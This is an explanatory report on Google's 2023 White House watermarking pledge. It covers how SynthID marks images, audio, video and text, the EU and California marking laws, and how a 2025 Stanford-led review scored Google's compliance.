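# Google's White House watermarking pledge, SynthID, and the score it received in Stanford researchers' 2025 review

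## What did Google promise the White House about AI-generated content?

On 21 July 2023, Google promised President Joe Biden's administration that it would develop ways for people to tell whether a picture, video or recording came from AI, and build tools that recognise the output of its own systems. This was the fifth of its eight voluntary commitments to the administration. Google responded mainly with SynthID, an invisible watermark and matching detector from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In 2025, researchers at Stanford, Brown and Harvard graded the signatories on their public record and gave Google four points out of four for this promise (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

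Seven companies signed on the first day: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The other commitments include testing models before release, guarding them against theft and publishing their limitations. None of the eight commitments came with a penalty. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), called them broadly worded and noted that they lacked an enforcement mechanism. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, responded that technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges. Wang and colleagues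 later described the lack of monitoring as a key design flaw. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did.

### Watermarks, provenance metadata and C2PA

The pledge mentions two techniques, and they fail in different ways.

A watermark is a signal in the content itself. It is made through small changes to a picture's pixels or a recording's sound, or through a slight bias in a text's choice of words. People do not notice it, but a matching detector can find it. Each detector looks for one particular watermark, so it cannot recognise AI content that is unmarked or that another company marked differently. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is real.

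Provenance metadata is information attached to a file, like the date and camera model a phone stores with a photograph. It can record which program made a picture, when, and how it was later edited, which is usually more detail than a watermark can hold. But the metadata is stored alongside the image rather than in it, so it is missing from screenshots and from copies uploaded to websites that strip metadata.

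The best-known standard for such metadata is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Each record carries a digital signature, which lets software check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. Eight of the signatories make audio or visual models, and Wang and colleagues found that six of those, including Google, sat on C2PA's steering committee.

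Neither technique is foolproof. In *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for California legislators, state senator Josh Becker argued that some marking methods still break when someone compresses a file, converts it to another format or adds noise to an image. He also listed spoofing, which means forging a mark, and argued that visible labels encourage people to assume that anything unlabeled is authentic.

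### What the pledge requires

The heading of the fifth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* calls for mechanisms that help users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both". One paragraph under the heading sets out the duties.

The pledge first commits companies to developing "provenance and/or watermarking systems" for audio or visual content from their publicly available systems. Because of the "and/or", a company that attached signed metadata to every image but never built a watermark could fairly claim to have kept this clause, even though a screenshot would remove the metadata.

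The mark should also identify the service or model that made the content, so a bare "this is AI" flag doesn't meet the pledge. Naming the service is enough, and the pledge doesn't require a version number or date. Companies don't have to include anything that identifies the user.

The companies also pledged to develop "tools or APIs" that determine whether their own system created a particular piece of content. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) The pledge therefore required Google to recognise its own output, but not a picture from OpenAI or Midjourney. Recognising other companies' output is harder, and it is what a person looking at a suspicious image usually needs.

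Finally, companies pledge to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", towards a technical framework for distinguishing content made by users from content made by AI. The pledge does not require them to produce one.

The pledge does not cover audiovisual content that is "readily distinguishable from reality", so on a plain reading, an AI-made cartoon needs no mark. It also excludes content designed to be readily recognisable as coming from a company's AI. The White House gave the default voices of AI assistants as the example.

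In the introduction to the same document, the White House went further than the commitment and wrote of making it easy for users to tell whether content is original or has been altered or generated by AI. The commitment omits the word "easy" and refers to AI-generated content, but doesn't mention genuine photographs altered with AI.

### What the wording leaves open

The pledge covers only audio and visual content. Its largest omission is text, so Google could have left all of its chatbots' text unmarked without breaking the pledge.

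The marking duty applies only to systems "within scope", which in July 2023 meant generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House illustrated the frontier with a list of released models: GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Read literally, the pledge excludes Google's image models already on the market on 21 July, because it covers only models more powerful than any then released. Whether it covers models Google launched later in 2023 is uncertain, because the White House offered no measure of overall power and appointed nobody to decide. It is also unclear whether an image model had to be more powerful than DALL-E 2, a system from 2022, or more powerful than every image model then available. A Google model might have met only the first standard.

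When the second group of companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed this wording. According to Wang and colleagues, the commitments now applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This removed the need to compare rivals' models, but under either version, the watermarking commitment doesn't cover a cheap, fast image generator that is slightly worse than the best one, even though it may well produce far more of the pictures people see. For indicators (yes-or-no tests) that depended on a particular model, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at each company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024.

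The pledge also sets no deadline for developing a watermark. It covers only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so a company that took three years to develop one could release unmarked generators in the meantime and still cite this clause. The White House said the companies were making the commitments immediately, which counts against such a loose reading, but it gave no date for any step.

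Most of the technical argument is about the word "robust". WilmerHale observed at the time that the commitment set no precise standard for watermarking. A mark might survive cropping but fail under heavy compression, or survive both but fail against someone deliberately trying to remove it. The pledge does not specify which of these a robust mark has to withstand, how often a detector may be wrong, or who gets to use the detector. The heading mentions enabling users to understand what they see, which suggests a public tool, but the detection clause requires only that companies develop one.

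### The laws that now cover the same ground

The companies meant the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Two such regulations now apply to Google, though none did in July 2023.

The first is the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, in a machine-readable format, as artificially generated or manipulated. Systems that reach the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from that day, while those already on sale had until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July 2026 and that took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).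 Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* (2026) notes that this was the only extension the Omnibus gave to Article 50. The grace period has ended, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems. A provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

Article 50(2) is broader than the pledge because it is not limited to frontier models and it covers text as well as audio, images and video. The coverage of text is already changing what companies do. In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models.

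The European Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026 to accompany the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but unlike with the White House commitments, a company that declines is still subject to the Act. Signatories gain predictability, because the Commission said in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) that enforcement against them would focus on whether they followed the code. Google announced on 24 July that it was signing. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) connected the decision with the company's work on C2PA and SynthID, and complained that people will find it harder to get the context they need if overlapping AI labels and legal notices flood the internet. The Commission now lists Google among the signatories of the code's section for providers.

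The second law is the California AI Transparency Act, which passed in 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which amended the act with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California must now embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the system creates or alters, as far as is technically feasible. Cropping, resizing and similar minor changes do not count as altering. The earlier version applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users.

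The California law seems to specify what the pledge left vague. The pledge calls for an identifier of the service or model, while the law requires the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Instead of "robust", the law's standard is a disclosure that is permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", which is much more demanding but still not something an engineer could test. The disclosure must also comply or work with widely recognised industry standards. The checking tool must be free and open to users, who can upload a file or give a web address, though providers may set reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use. SB 1000 removed the duty to offer users a visible label. Like the pledge, the law does not require text to be marked.

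California will also require large online platforms to let users inspect provenance information from 1 January 2027, and some cameras and other capture devices to embed it from 2028, according to Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The title puts the law's effective date one day earlier than the statute does. The announcement quotes the three academics who chaired the European working group on marking, who say that the California law was instrumental in shaping the EU code and that the two sets of rules are aligned. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced that Newsom had also approved a ban on deleting digital watermarks. The White House pledge contained no such ban, since it bound only the companies that make the content and not the people who pass it on.

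### Whether the pledge still has force in the United States

The pledge has never had legal force. Whether it survives as a public promise is less clear. A later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments. No federal law on marking AI-generated content has replaced them. In August 2026, Becker spoke of an "absence of federal leadership". WilmerHale reported in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) that the heads of leading AI companies met President Donald Trump in late September to endorse an approach that prefers self-regulation to government oversight.

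Whether the watermarking pledge still applies depends on what counts as "regulations covering substantially the same issues", and the White House never specified whose regulations it meant. If a state law is enough, the pledge ended in August 2026, when California's duties began. It seems more natural to read a promise to the federal government as ending only with a federal rule, in which case Google's commitment to the public still applies nationwide. The difference is probably small in practice, because Google would gain little from marking its pictures only in California.

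## What did Google build to meet the pledge, and how does it work?

Google announced SynthID on 29 August 2023, 39 days after making the pledge. Gowal and Kohli (2023), in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, described the first release as a beta for a limited number of customers on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI developers. Those customers could watermark images from Imagen, Google's image generator, and check images for the watermark.

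Google released SynthID less than six weeks after the pledge, so work on it almost certainly began earlier, though the pledge may have hurried the release. Jamie Hayes and Pushmeet Kohli, who both worked on SynthID, had co-written a 2020 paper on tracing digital media after people edit it.

### From images to audio, video and text

Google extended the watermark to audio on 16 November 2023, when it introduced its music generator, Lyria. In Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023), the company promised to watermark everything Lyria published. The first product was Dream Track, an experiment that let a few YouTube creators generate 30-second soundtracks in the styles of artists such as Charlie Puth and Sia.

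Google extended SynthID to video and text on 14 May 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), the watermark would appear in all videos that the Veo model made in VideoFX, an experimental video tool, and in text from the Gemini chatbot's app and website.

By 31 December 2024, the cut-off for the 2025 review, Google had said that these products carried the mark:

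| Content | Marked products | Google's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Imagen 2 and 3 on Vertex AI; the ImageFX and Whisk image tools | Google DeepMind's *SynthID*; van den Oord and Roman |
| Video | Veo and Veo 2, including in VideoFX and on Vertex AI | Google DeepMind; van den Oord and Roman |
| Music | Lyria, including Dream Track | Google DeepMind |
| Text | Gemini app and website | Google DeepMind |

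Some of these entries rest on a general statement rather than an announcement about the specific product. In *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3*, van den Oord and Roman (2024) wrote on 16 December that Veo 2's videos carried the watermark "just like the rest of our image and video generation models". That would cover Whisk, which runs on Imagen 3 and launched the same day, and Veo on Vertex AI, which Barkley (2024) had announced two weeks earlier in *Veo and Imagen 3*. The statement is clear and its date suits the review, but it is Google's own description of its products.

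It is less certain that SynthID covers speech. On 30 October 2024, Borsos, Sharifi and Tagliasacchi wrote in *Pushing the frontiers of audio generation* that Google was "incorporating" SynthID into audio from its new speech models. These models produce NotebookLM's Audio Overviews, in which two AI hosts discuss a user's documents. They also produce Illuminate's spoken discussions of research papers. The wording suggests the work was unfinished, and it isn't clear whether Google completed it by the end of 2024.

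The plan also covered only "non-transient" audio, which presumably left out speech that a product plays once and doesn't save, such as an assistant's side of a live conversation. The pledge exempts the default voices of AI assistants anyway. Automatic dubbing on YouTube is a harder case because a dubbed track stays online with the video. Borsos and colleagues listed dubbing among the products that used Google's speech technology but didn't say whether the tracks carried a watermark.

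### How much Google has marked

Google said in May 2025 that it had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Google's later post *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the total at over 20 billion. By May 2026, it had passed 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio (InfoQ, 2026). The latest figures, from 7 October 2026, are more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). Between May and October, then, Google marked roughly half a billion images and videos a day, and the audio total quadrupled.

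The earlier and later totals may not be comparable, because Google's researchers described the 10 billion as "images and video frames", while the recent totals are for images and videos. An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second counts as one video but contains 192 frames. None of the totals shows what share of Google's output carries the mark, which is what matters for the pledge.

### How the image watermark works

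*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the image system. SynthID adds its watermark after a picture has been generated. Some other methods add the watermark during generation, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the watermark to a particular model. Google has many image models and keeps replacing them, so it wanted a single watermark that would work for all of them. The disadvantage of adding the watermark afterward is that it alters a finished picture and causes a delay, which the team aimed to keep below 10% of the generation time.

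SynthID uses two neural networks to watermark pictures and detect the watermark. The encoder hides a short message in the finished picture by slightly changing its pixel values, which leaves the picture looking the same. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score that indicates whether the watermark is present, without needing the original picture or the user's prompt.

Google trains the networks so that the mark survives ordinary editing. In simplified form, training looks for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that minimise

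E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is a picture, and τ is a random edit such as a crop, a small rotation or JPEG compression. The function ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The first term penalises the networks when the decoder misses the mark in an edited watermarked picture, and the second when it finds a mark in a picture that never had one. E is the average over many pictures and edits. The final condition limits the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked version to a small amount, ε. Raising this limit would make the mark easier to detect but also more visible.

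The team found that no formula measured the watermark's visibility well enough, so it relied on people. During development, team members looked at marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate of 40% to 60%, which is close to guessing. For SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, outside raters gave 10,000 ratings of 1,000 generated images, split evenly between marked and unmarked versions. The raters looked for visible flaws without seeing the original. SynthID-O added fewer flaws than any of the seven other watermarks in the comparison, although Google ran the study itself.

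The encoder also fits its pattern to each picture. If it used the same pattern in every picture, a forger could copy it from an AI image onto a real photograph.

#### From a score to an answer

The decoder produces a score, and Google has to decide how high it must be before a detector reports a watermark. Gowal and colleagues favour comparing the score with those of a reference set of unmarked pictures. If the set has 999 pictures, a new unmarked picture similar to them would outscore them all only about once in 1,000 times. The system can also compare the score with those of marked pictures, and decline to answer when the evidence is unclear. Customers in the 2023 beta saw three possible results: detected, possibly detected and not detected.

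The decoder reads the hidden message, or payload, separately from detecting the watermark. SynthID-O can store 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, about as much information as 17 characters of plain text. Many other watermarks have no separate detection score, and their detectors instead count how many bits match a message supplied in advance. SynthID's decoder can detect the watermark without being given the message, and software can skip reading the message when a yes-or-no answer is enough.

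The payload matters because the pledge calls for an identifier of the service or model that made the content. Gowal and colleagues describe using the payload to distinguish between Google's models and between outside customers who share the system. They don't list what Google puts in the payload for its own products, so readers can't tell how specific the identifier is.

Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't change the watermark in a picture that is already online. Each new encoder therefore creates another version of the watermark that detectors have to recognise for years.

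#### Images that Google may leave unmarked

A watermark is hard to hide in a logo with a few flat colours, a piece of pixel art or a nearly blank image, because even small changes can show. Making the mark invisible in these images can weaken it in all others. Gowal and colleagues write that Google "can decide" not to mark nearly uniform images, and that simple statistics are enough to find them.

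The paper presents the filter as an option and doesn't report whether Google uses it. It also states that SynthID marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery. If Google does use the filter, the loss is probably small, because a nearly blank picture is unlikely to fool anyone. However, the pledge explicitly exempts such pictures only if they are readily distinguishable from reality.

Google also goes further than it promised by marking pictures that its AI has edited but not created. On its current product page, *Google SynthID*, Google DeepMind invites users to check whether Google AI created or altered a file.

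### Audio and video

Google has disclosed less about how it marks sound. SynthID first converts the audio wave into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional picture of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. It adds the watermark to that picture, then converts the result back into sound. Google DeepMind says this last step uses properties of audio that keep the mark inaudible, but it doesn't specify which ones. The detector can look for the mark at different points in a track, which helps when someone has mixed a generated passage into a human recording.

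SynthID watermarks video using a technique based on the one for still images. It marks the pixels of every frame, so a short clip cut from a longer video should still contain marked frames. The soundtrack has its own watermark. PPC Land gives the example of a video in which Gemini's checking tool finds a watermark in the audio between ten and twenty seconds but none in the pictures, as might happen if someone added a synthetic voice to real footage. By 2026 Google was also watermarking the live speech from Gemini 3.5 Live Translate.

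### Text, which the pledge didn't cover

For text, SynthID changes how the chatbot chooses its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. SynthID uses a method called tournament sampling to influence which token the model chooses. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in Nature in October 2024.

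Google DeepMind uses the unfinished sentence "My favorite tropical fruits are" to illustrate how a model chooses a token. If the model gives mango a probability of 50%, lychee 30%, papaya 15% and durian 5%, it would normally draw one word at random with those odds. With tournament sampling, it draws several words, say mango, lychee, mango and papaya, and puts them in pairs.

The system uses a secret key and the last few words of the text to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 in each round. In the first round, mango gets 0 while lychee and papaya get 1, so lychee beats the first mango and papaya beats the second. In the second round, with new scores, lychee gets 0 and papaya gets 1, so the chatbot writes "papaya". When two candidates tie, the system picks one at random. The real system uses many more rounds.

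Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores for each word of a text. The scores average about one half in ordinary writing, because the writer didn't know the key, and higher in marked writing, because the watermarking process tends to select words with high scores. A single word is no evidence, but the difference becomes clear over a longer passage. Google DeepMind puts the minimum for detection at about three sentences.

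The method needs several plausible words to choose from. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly every candidate in the tournament will be "Paris", so the winner provides no evidence of a watermark. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the mark is weaker when the model answers factual questions or recites text, such as a Wordsworth poem.

Dathathri and colleagues also tested whether the watermark made Gemini's answers worse. They compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses in a live experiment (nearly 20 million responses, according to AgentWiki) and found no meaningful difference. The experiment does not show how well the watermark survives rewriting.

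Google released the text watermark as open-source software in October 2024, so other developers can add it to their own models. The pledge did not include any of this work. Google was also early, as Constantin reported that OpenAI did not begin watermarking ChatGPT's text until October 2026.

### Work with other companies

The pledge also commits Google to working with its peers, "as appropriate", on a common technical framework. As part of that work, Google sits on C2PA's steering committee and attaches C2PA's provenance metadata, called Content Credentials, to images from its Nano Banana Pro model. These images therefore carry both a watermark and a signed record. InfoQ reported in May 2026 that Google would extend the credentials to images and video from the camera app on Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones. Credentials could help show that real photographs are genuine, which a watermark detector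 can't do.

Google also supports *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, voluntary guidance for organisations that build the technology, create media with it or distribute the results. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, published the guidance in February 2023, before the pledge. It sets out good practice but does not define a technical format.

More unusually, Google has persuaded competitors to use its watermark. In July 2026 Massin named five partners: Apple, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. OpenAI had adopted SynthID in May. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that by 7 October Google's detector could recognise marked media from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Support for Apple was due "soon". ElevenLabs was missing from the October list, and there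 is no sign yet that the detector can recognise its audio.

These partnerships go beyond the pledge's detection clause, which required Google to recognise only its own output. But they don't create a common framework for the industry. Meta, for example, has a separate checker for its own images. Any company can implement C2PA's published standard, but the image version of SynthID is proprietary, so other companies need an agreement with Google to use it.

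### Does Google connect SynthID with the pledge?

Google's launch announcements for the image, audio, video and text watermarks don't mention the White House. The closest is the 2023 image announcement, where Gowal and Kohli wrote that Google was committed to "safe, secure, and trustworthy approaches", using the three adjectives in the title of the White House document. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues opened their paper by saying that leading AI companies, including Google, had committed to responsible practices such as provenance, but they didn't specify which commitment they meant.

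The explicit connection comes from others, including the 2025 review and PPC Land, which dates the launch from the pledge.

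## What score did Google get in the 2025 review, and by what criteria?

Google received all four points available for the watermarking pledge and 23 of 30 points (76.7%) across its eight commitments. The overall score put it third among the 16 signatories, behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%).

Two of the review's four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, are at Stanford. Jennifer Wang is at Brown and Kayla Huang at Harvard. The four posted the paper online on 11 August 2025 and revised it on 24 September. A shortened version appeared in October in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

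### How the researchers scored the companies

The White House never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers wrote their own test. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, and took the wording of each indicator from the commitments. The commitment on public reporting became seven indicators, the one on watermarking became four, and the one on outside reporting of vulnerabilities became two.

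The researchers awarded points based only on documents that a company had published itself, and they stopped collecting these on 31 December 2024. They read hundreds of documents, including blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and used the AI search service Perplexity to find more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses. An independent test of how easily SynthID can be removed therefore couldn't have affected Google's score, whatever the result.

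The researchers asked Perplexity what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", which was more than six months before the pledge. The review therefore measures whether a company's conduct matched its promises, but not whether the promises changed that conduct. Wang and colleagues say companies should explain that in future progress reports.

Two authors separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the other 117 until they agreed. The paper calls the initial result "substantial agreement", which seems generous because companies earned slightly more than half of the available points, and two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and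 to differences in how much detail the companies published.

The researchers also developed the detailed criteria while they were scoring, partly in response to these disagreements. This probably made the criteria easier to apply, but it means the researchers had seen some of the evidence before they decided what would count as enough.

The researchers used yes-or-no scoring because narrow questions leave less to the scorer's judgment, and because choosing between 0 and 1 is easier than placing a company on a longer scale. They accept that this can discard useful information. They published their evidence so that other people could score the companies differently.

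The researchers also defend their reliance on company documents, arguing that the companies made these promises in public, have said they support transparency, and can publish more if they want a better score. But a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. This matters most for subjects such as security, where companies have good reasons for secrecy, and much less for SynthID, which Google had strong reasons to publicise.

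### How Google earned its four points

The criteria and evidence below come from the appendices to the full paper by Wang and colleagues.

| Indicator | What the company had to do | Google's score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust provenance or watermarking for audio | Develop and implement provenance or watermarking for audio from "any of their publicly available AI models" | 1 | SynthID watermarks and identifies AI-generated content |
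| Robust provenance or watermarking for visual content | Do the same for visual content | 1 | SynthID, with the same explanation |
| Tools or APIs to detect the company's own content | Develop tools to verify whether its own tools created a piece of content | 1 | SynthID can determine whether Google's models generated the content |
| Work with peers and standards bodies on a technical framework | Collaborate towards a standard technical framework for authenticating content | 1 | Google contributed to the Partnership on AI's Synthetic Media Framework |

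SynthID accounts for three of the four points, and the authors cite the same undated Google DeepMind web page for all three.

They also mention an "associated scientific paper" in their explanation for the detection point, but they don't name it, and their reference list contains no paper on SynthID. They most likely meant the study of the text watermark that Google's researchers published in Nature in October 2024, because Google's paper on the image watermark didn't appear until 2025, after the cut-off. If so, they supported a point about audio and visual content with research on text, which the pledge doesn't cover. Google would probably have earned the point anyway, because some of its cloud customers had been able to check images for the watermark since August 2023.

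The evidence for the fourth point is a poor fit too. The Partnership on AI's framework predates the pledge and isn't a technical standard. Google's seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which does publish a technical standard, would have been better evidence. The paper discusses C2PA elsewhere but doesn't cite it when explaining this point.

All four points therefore seem right under the review's criteria, even though the authors could have justified two of them better.

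### How the overall score adds up

Google lost seven points on the other commitments:

| Commitment | Google's points | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | 2 of 3 | Tests of how Gemini interacts with other systems and uses tools |
| Sharing information on risks | 3 of 4 | A lasting arrangement for sharing non-public information with government |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 1 of 3 | Published details of security for Gemini's weights, and of a programme to detect insider threats |
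| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | 1 of 2 | A new bounty, contest or prize for finding flaws |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 of 4 | Nothing |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Results of outside tests of Gemini |
| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 | Nothing |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | A programme to help citizens understand AI, a point no company earned |

Without the watermarking pledge, Google would have scored 19 out of 26 points, or 73.1%. The pledge raised its overall score by 3.6 percentage points. It didn't affect Google's place among the leaders, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also received all four points for it.

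The overall score gives more weight to commitments with more indicators. Public reporting counts for seven points, for example, and outside reporting of vulnerabilities for two. If all eight commitments counted equally, Google's score would be

(2/3 + 3/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 + 6/7 + 1 + 2/3) ÷ 8 ≈ 72%

Microsoft would then overtake Google with 74%, mainly because it did better on protecting model weights and on outside reporting of vulnerabilities.

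Google's lost point on vulnerabilities is debatable. The commitment explicitly allowed companies to choose between setting up a new bounty, contest or prize and adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Google took the second option but received half marks because the researchers made each option a separate indicator.

The text of the longer paper, first posted in August 2025, gives Google a higher score of 80.0% and ranks it behind three companies tied at 83.3%. But the paper's detailed table lists Google at 23 points, or 76.7%, and the conference version also uses 76.7%, so the lower figure is the one to rely on.

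### How the other companies scored on the pledge

Fourteen of the 16 companies received 100% on this pledge, and the average score was 92.2%, the highest for any of the eight commitments.

Half of the signatories don't make audio or visual models, so they had nothing to mark under the pledge. Wang and colleagues gave these companies all four points by default. This is defensible, since a company can't break a promise about products it doesn't have, but it inflates the average. The researchers acknowledge this and say that such companies satisfied the indicators "vacuously".

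The default rule also fits awkwardly with the criteria. The review's explanation of the default points for companies such as Cohere and IBM refers only to their flagship models, but the criteria cover any publicly available model. A company whose flagship model only generates text could, in principle, receive the default points while offering a less prominent image generator.

The better comparison is among the eight companies that the authors identified as making audio or visual models:

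| Company | Score on the pledge |
|---|---|
| Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 100% |
| Stability AI | 75% |
| Apple | 0% |

These scores average 84.4%, slightly above the 83.9% given in the paper. Google got the highest possible score, but so did most of its direct competitors, so the review can't show whether SynthID is better than their systems.

Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generators, lost only the audio point, because the researchers found no relevant evidence. Apple had less time than the others because it signed in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off, while Google had 17 months.

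### What the criteria don't test

The word "robust" appears in the names of the audio and visual indicators but not in the criteria for awarding the points. To earn the same two points that Google got for SynthID, a company had to develop and implement a watermark or provenance system, but it didn't have to show that the mark survived a crop, a screenshot or a deliberate attempt to remove it.

The phrase "any of their publicly available AI models" is also ambiguous. It could require a company to mark the output of only one model or of all of them. The phrase comes from the pledge, where "any" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means all models, Google's point for audio is harder to justify, because it isn't clear that Google was marking all of its generated speech by the end of 2024.

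Stability AI's score suggests that the authors took the lenient view. The company earned the full visual point for building Content Credentials, C2PA's signed metadata, into its API, even though it also releases model weights openly and someone who runs a downloaded model can make pictures without using the API.

Stability AI earned the detection point with the same evidence. The review therefore gives signed metadata the same credit as SynthID's detector, although a screenshot removes the metadata.

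The detection criterion doesn't require any particular accuracy or public access. A company could earn the point without publishing how often its tool misses marked content or wrongly flags unmarked content. A tool available only to selected business customers would count as much as one on a free website.

Google lost the public reporting point for adversarial testing because it described outside tests of Gemini without giving the results. This criterion followed the commitments, in which the White House explicitly asked for adversarial test results but not for test results on watermarks.

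The four indicators also omit the pledge's requirement that the mark identify the service or model that made the content. This would have been a useful test of Google, which hasn't published what its image watermark records about its products.

The criteria are stricter than the pledge in one respect, because they don't limit the duty to models more powerful than the industry frontier. Google couldn't have avoided the test by arguing that its image generators were too weak to count. Like the pledge's heading, the criteria also required companies to put their marking systems into use, so a laboratory prototype couldn't have earned Google the audio and visual points.

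Wang and colleagues would probably accept many of these criticisms, since their first recommendation is that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence needed to show that a company has met it. They had to turn a vague promise into something they could score from public documents. The resulting score is good evidence that Google built and used a marking system, but it is little evidence of how well the system works.

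### The MIT Technology Review and Brennan Center checks

The journalist Melissa Heikkilä had already checked on the commitments for MIT Technology Review in July 2024, a year after the first companies signed. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise. Google and five others replied, but Inflection AI did not. Her article also included comments from outside researchers.

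Wang and colleagues write that her article reported progress on watermarking and red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it. She found less evidence that companies were sharing information, helping outsiders report flaws or reporting publicly on their systems. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers, though they covered more companies and looked at far more than the companies' brief replies. This agreement only modestly supports Google's score, because both checks relied heavily on what the companies said about themselves.

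In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked Google and other signatories for updates on the White House commitments and on a separate accord about AI and elections, which 27 companies had signed in Munich that February. Its published analysis, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), rates only the Munich accord, so it doesn't provide a second score for the White House pledge, although the accord also mentions watermarking as a way to verify content.

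The Brennan Center's analysis has a middle rating for partial progress, which the Stanford-led review lacks. Its methodological appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), shows how this worked for Google. The Brennan Center rated the commitment as partly met when Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, but gave the top rating when Google described specific programmes in a reply to Senator Mark Warner. This scale can distinguish a vague claim from a detailed one, but it also rewards companies for writing fuller replies. The Brennan Center did not independently check the companies' claims.

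Google was one of six companies that answered all three requests for information on the accord, which came from Warner, the accord's own website and the Brennan Center. The Brennan Center published Google's reply, which also covered the White House commitments, along with other companies' replies. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described invisible watermarks in images and video from the company's Nova models, and C2PA metadata in the images.

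In its reply, sent on 17 January 2025 and published in the same collection of emails, Google linked SynthID to the watermarking commitment, which it had not done in its SynthID launch announcements. Under that commitment, it listed its improvements to SynthID first, then its work with C2PA. It also mentioned rules requiring disclosure of AI-generated material in election advertisements and realistic YouTube videos. Those rules may help viewers, but they depend on people admitting that they used AI, so they can't replace a watermark or a detector.

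Google could score 100% without its technology being mature, because the review awarded points for having a system. Just over two weeks after the review's cut-off, Google told the Brennan Center that these technical solutions were "still nascent and case-specific", though it called them a step towards tools that could work at scale.

Inflection received the same 100% as Google in the review, even though the company replied that it did not yet have a formal watermarking system and was still researching its options.

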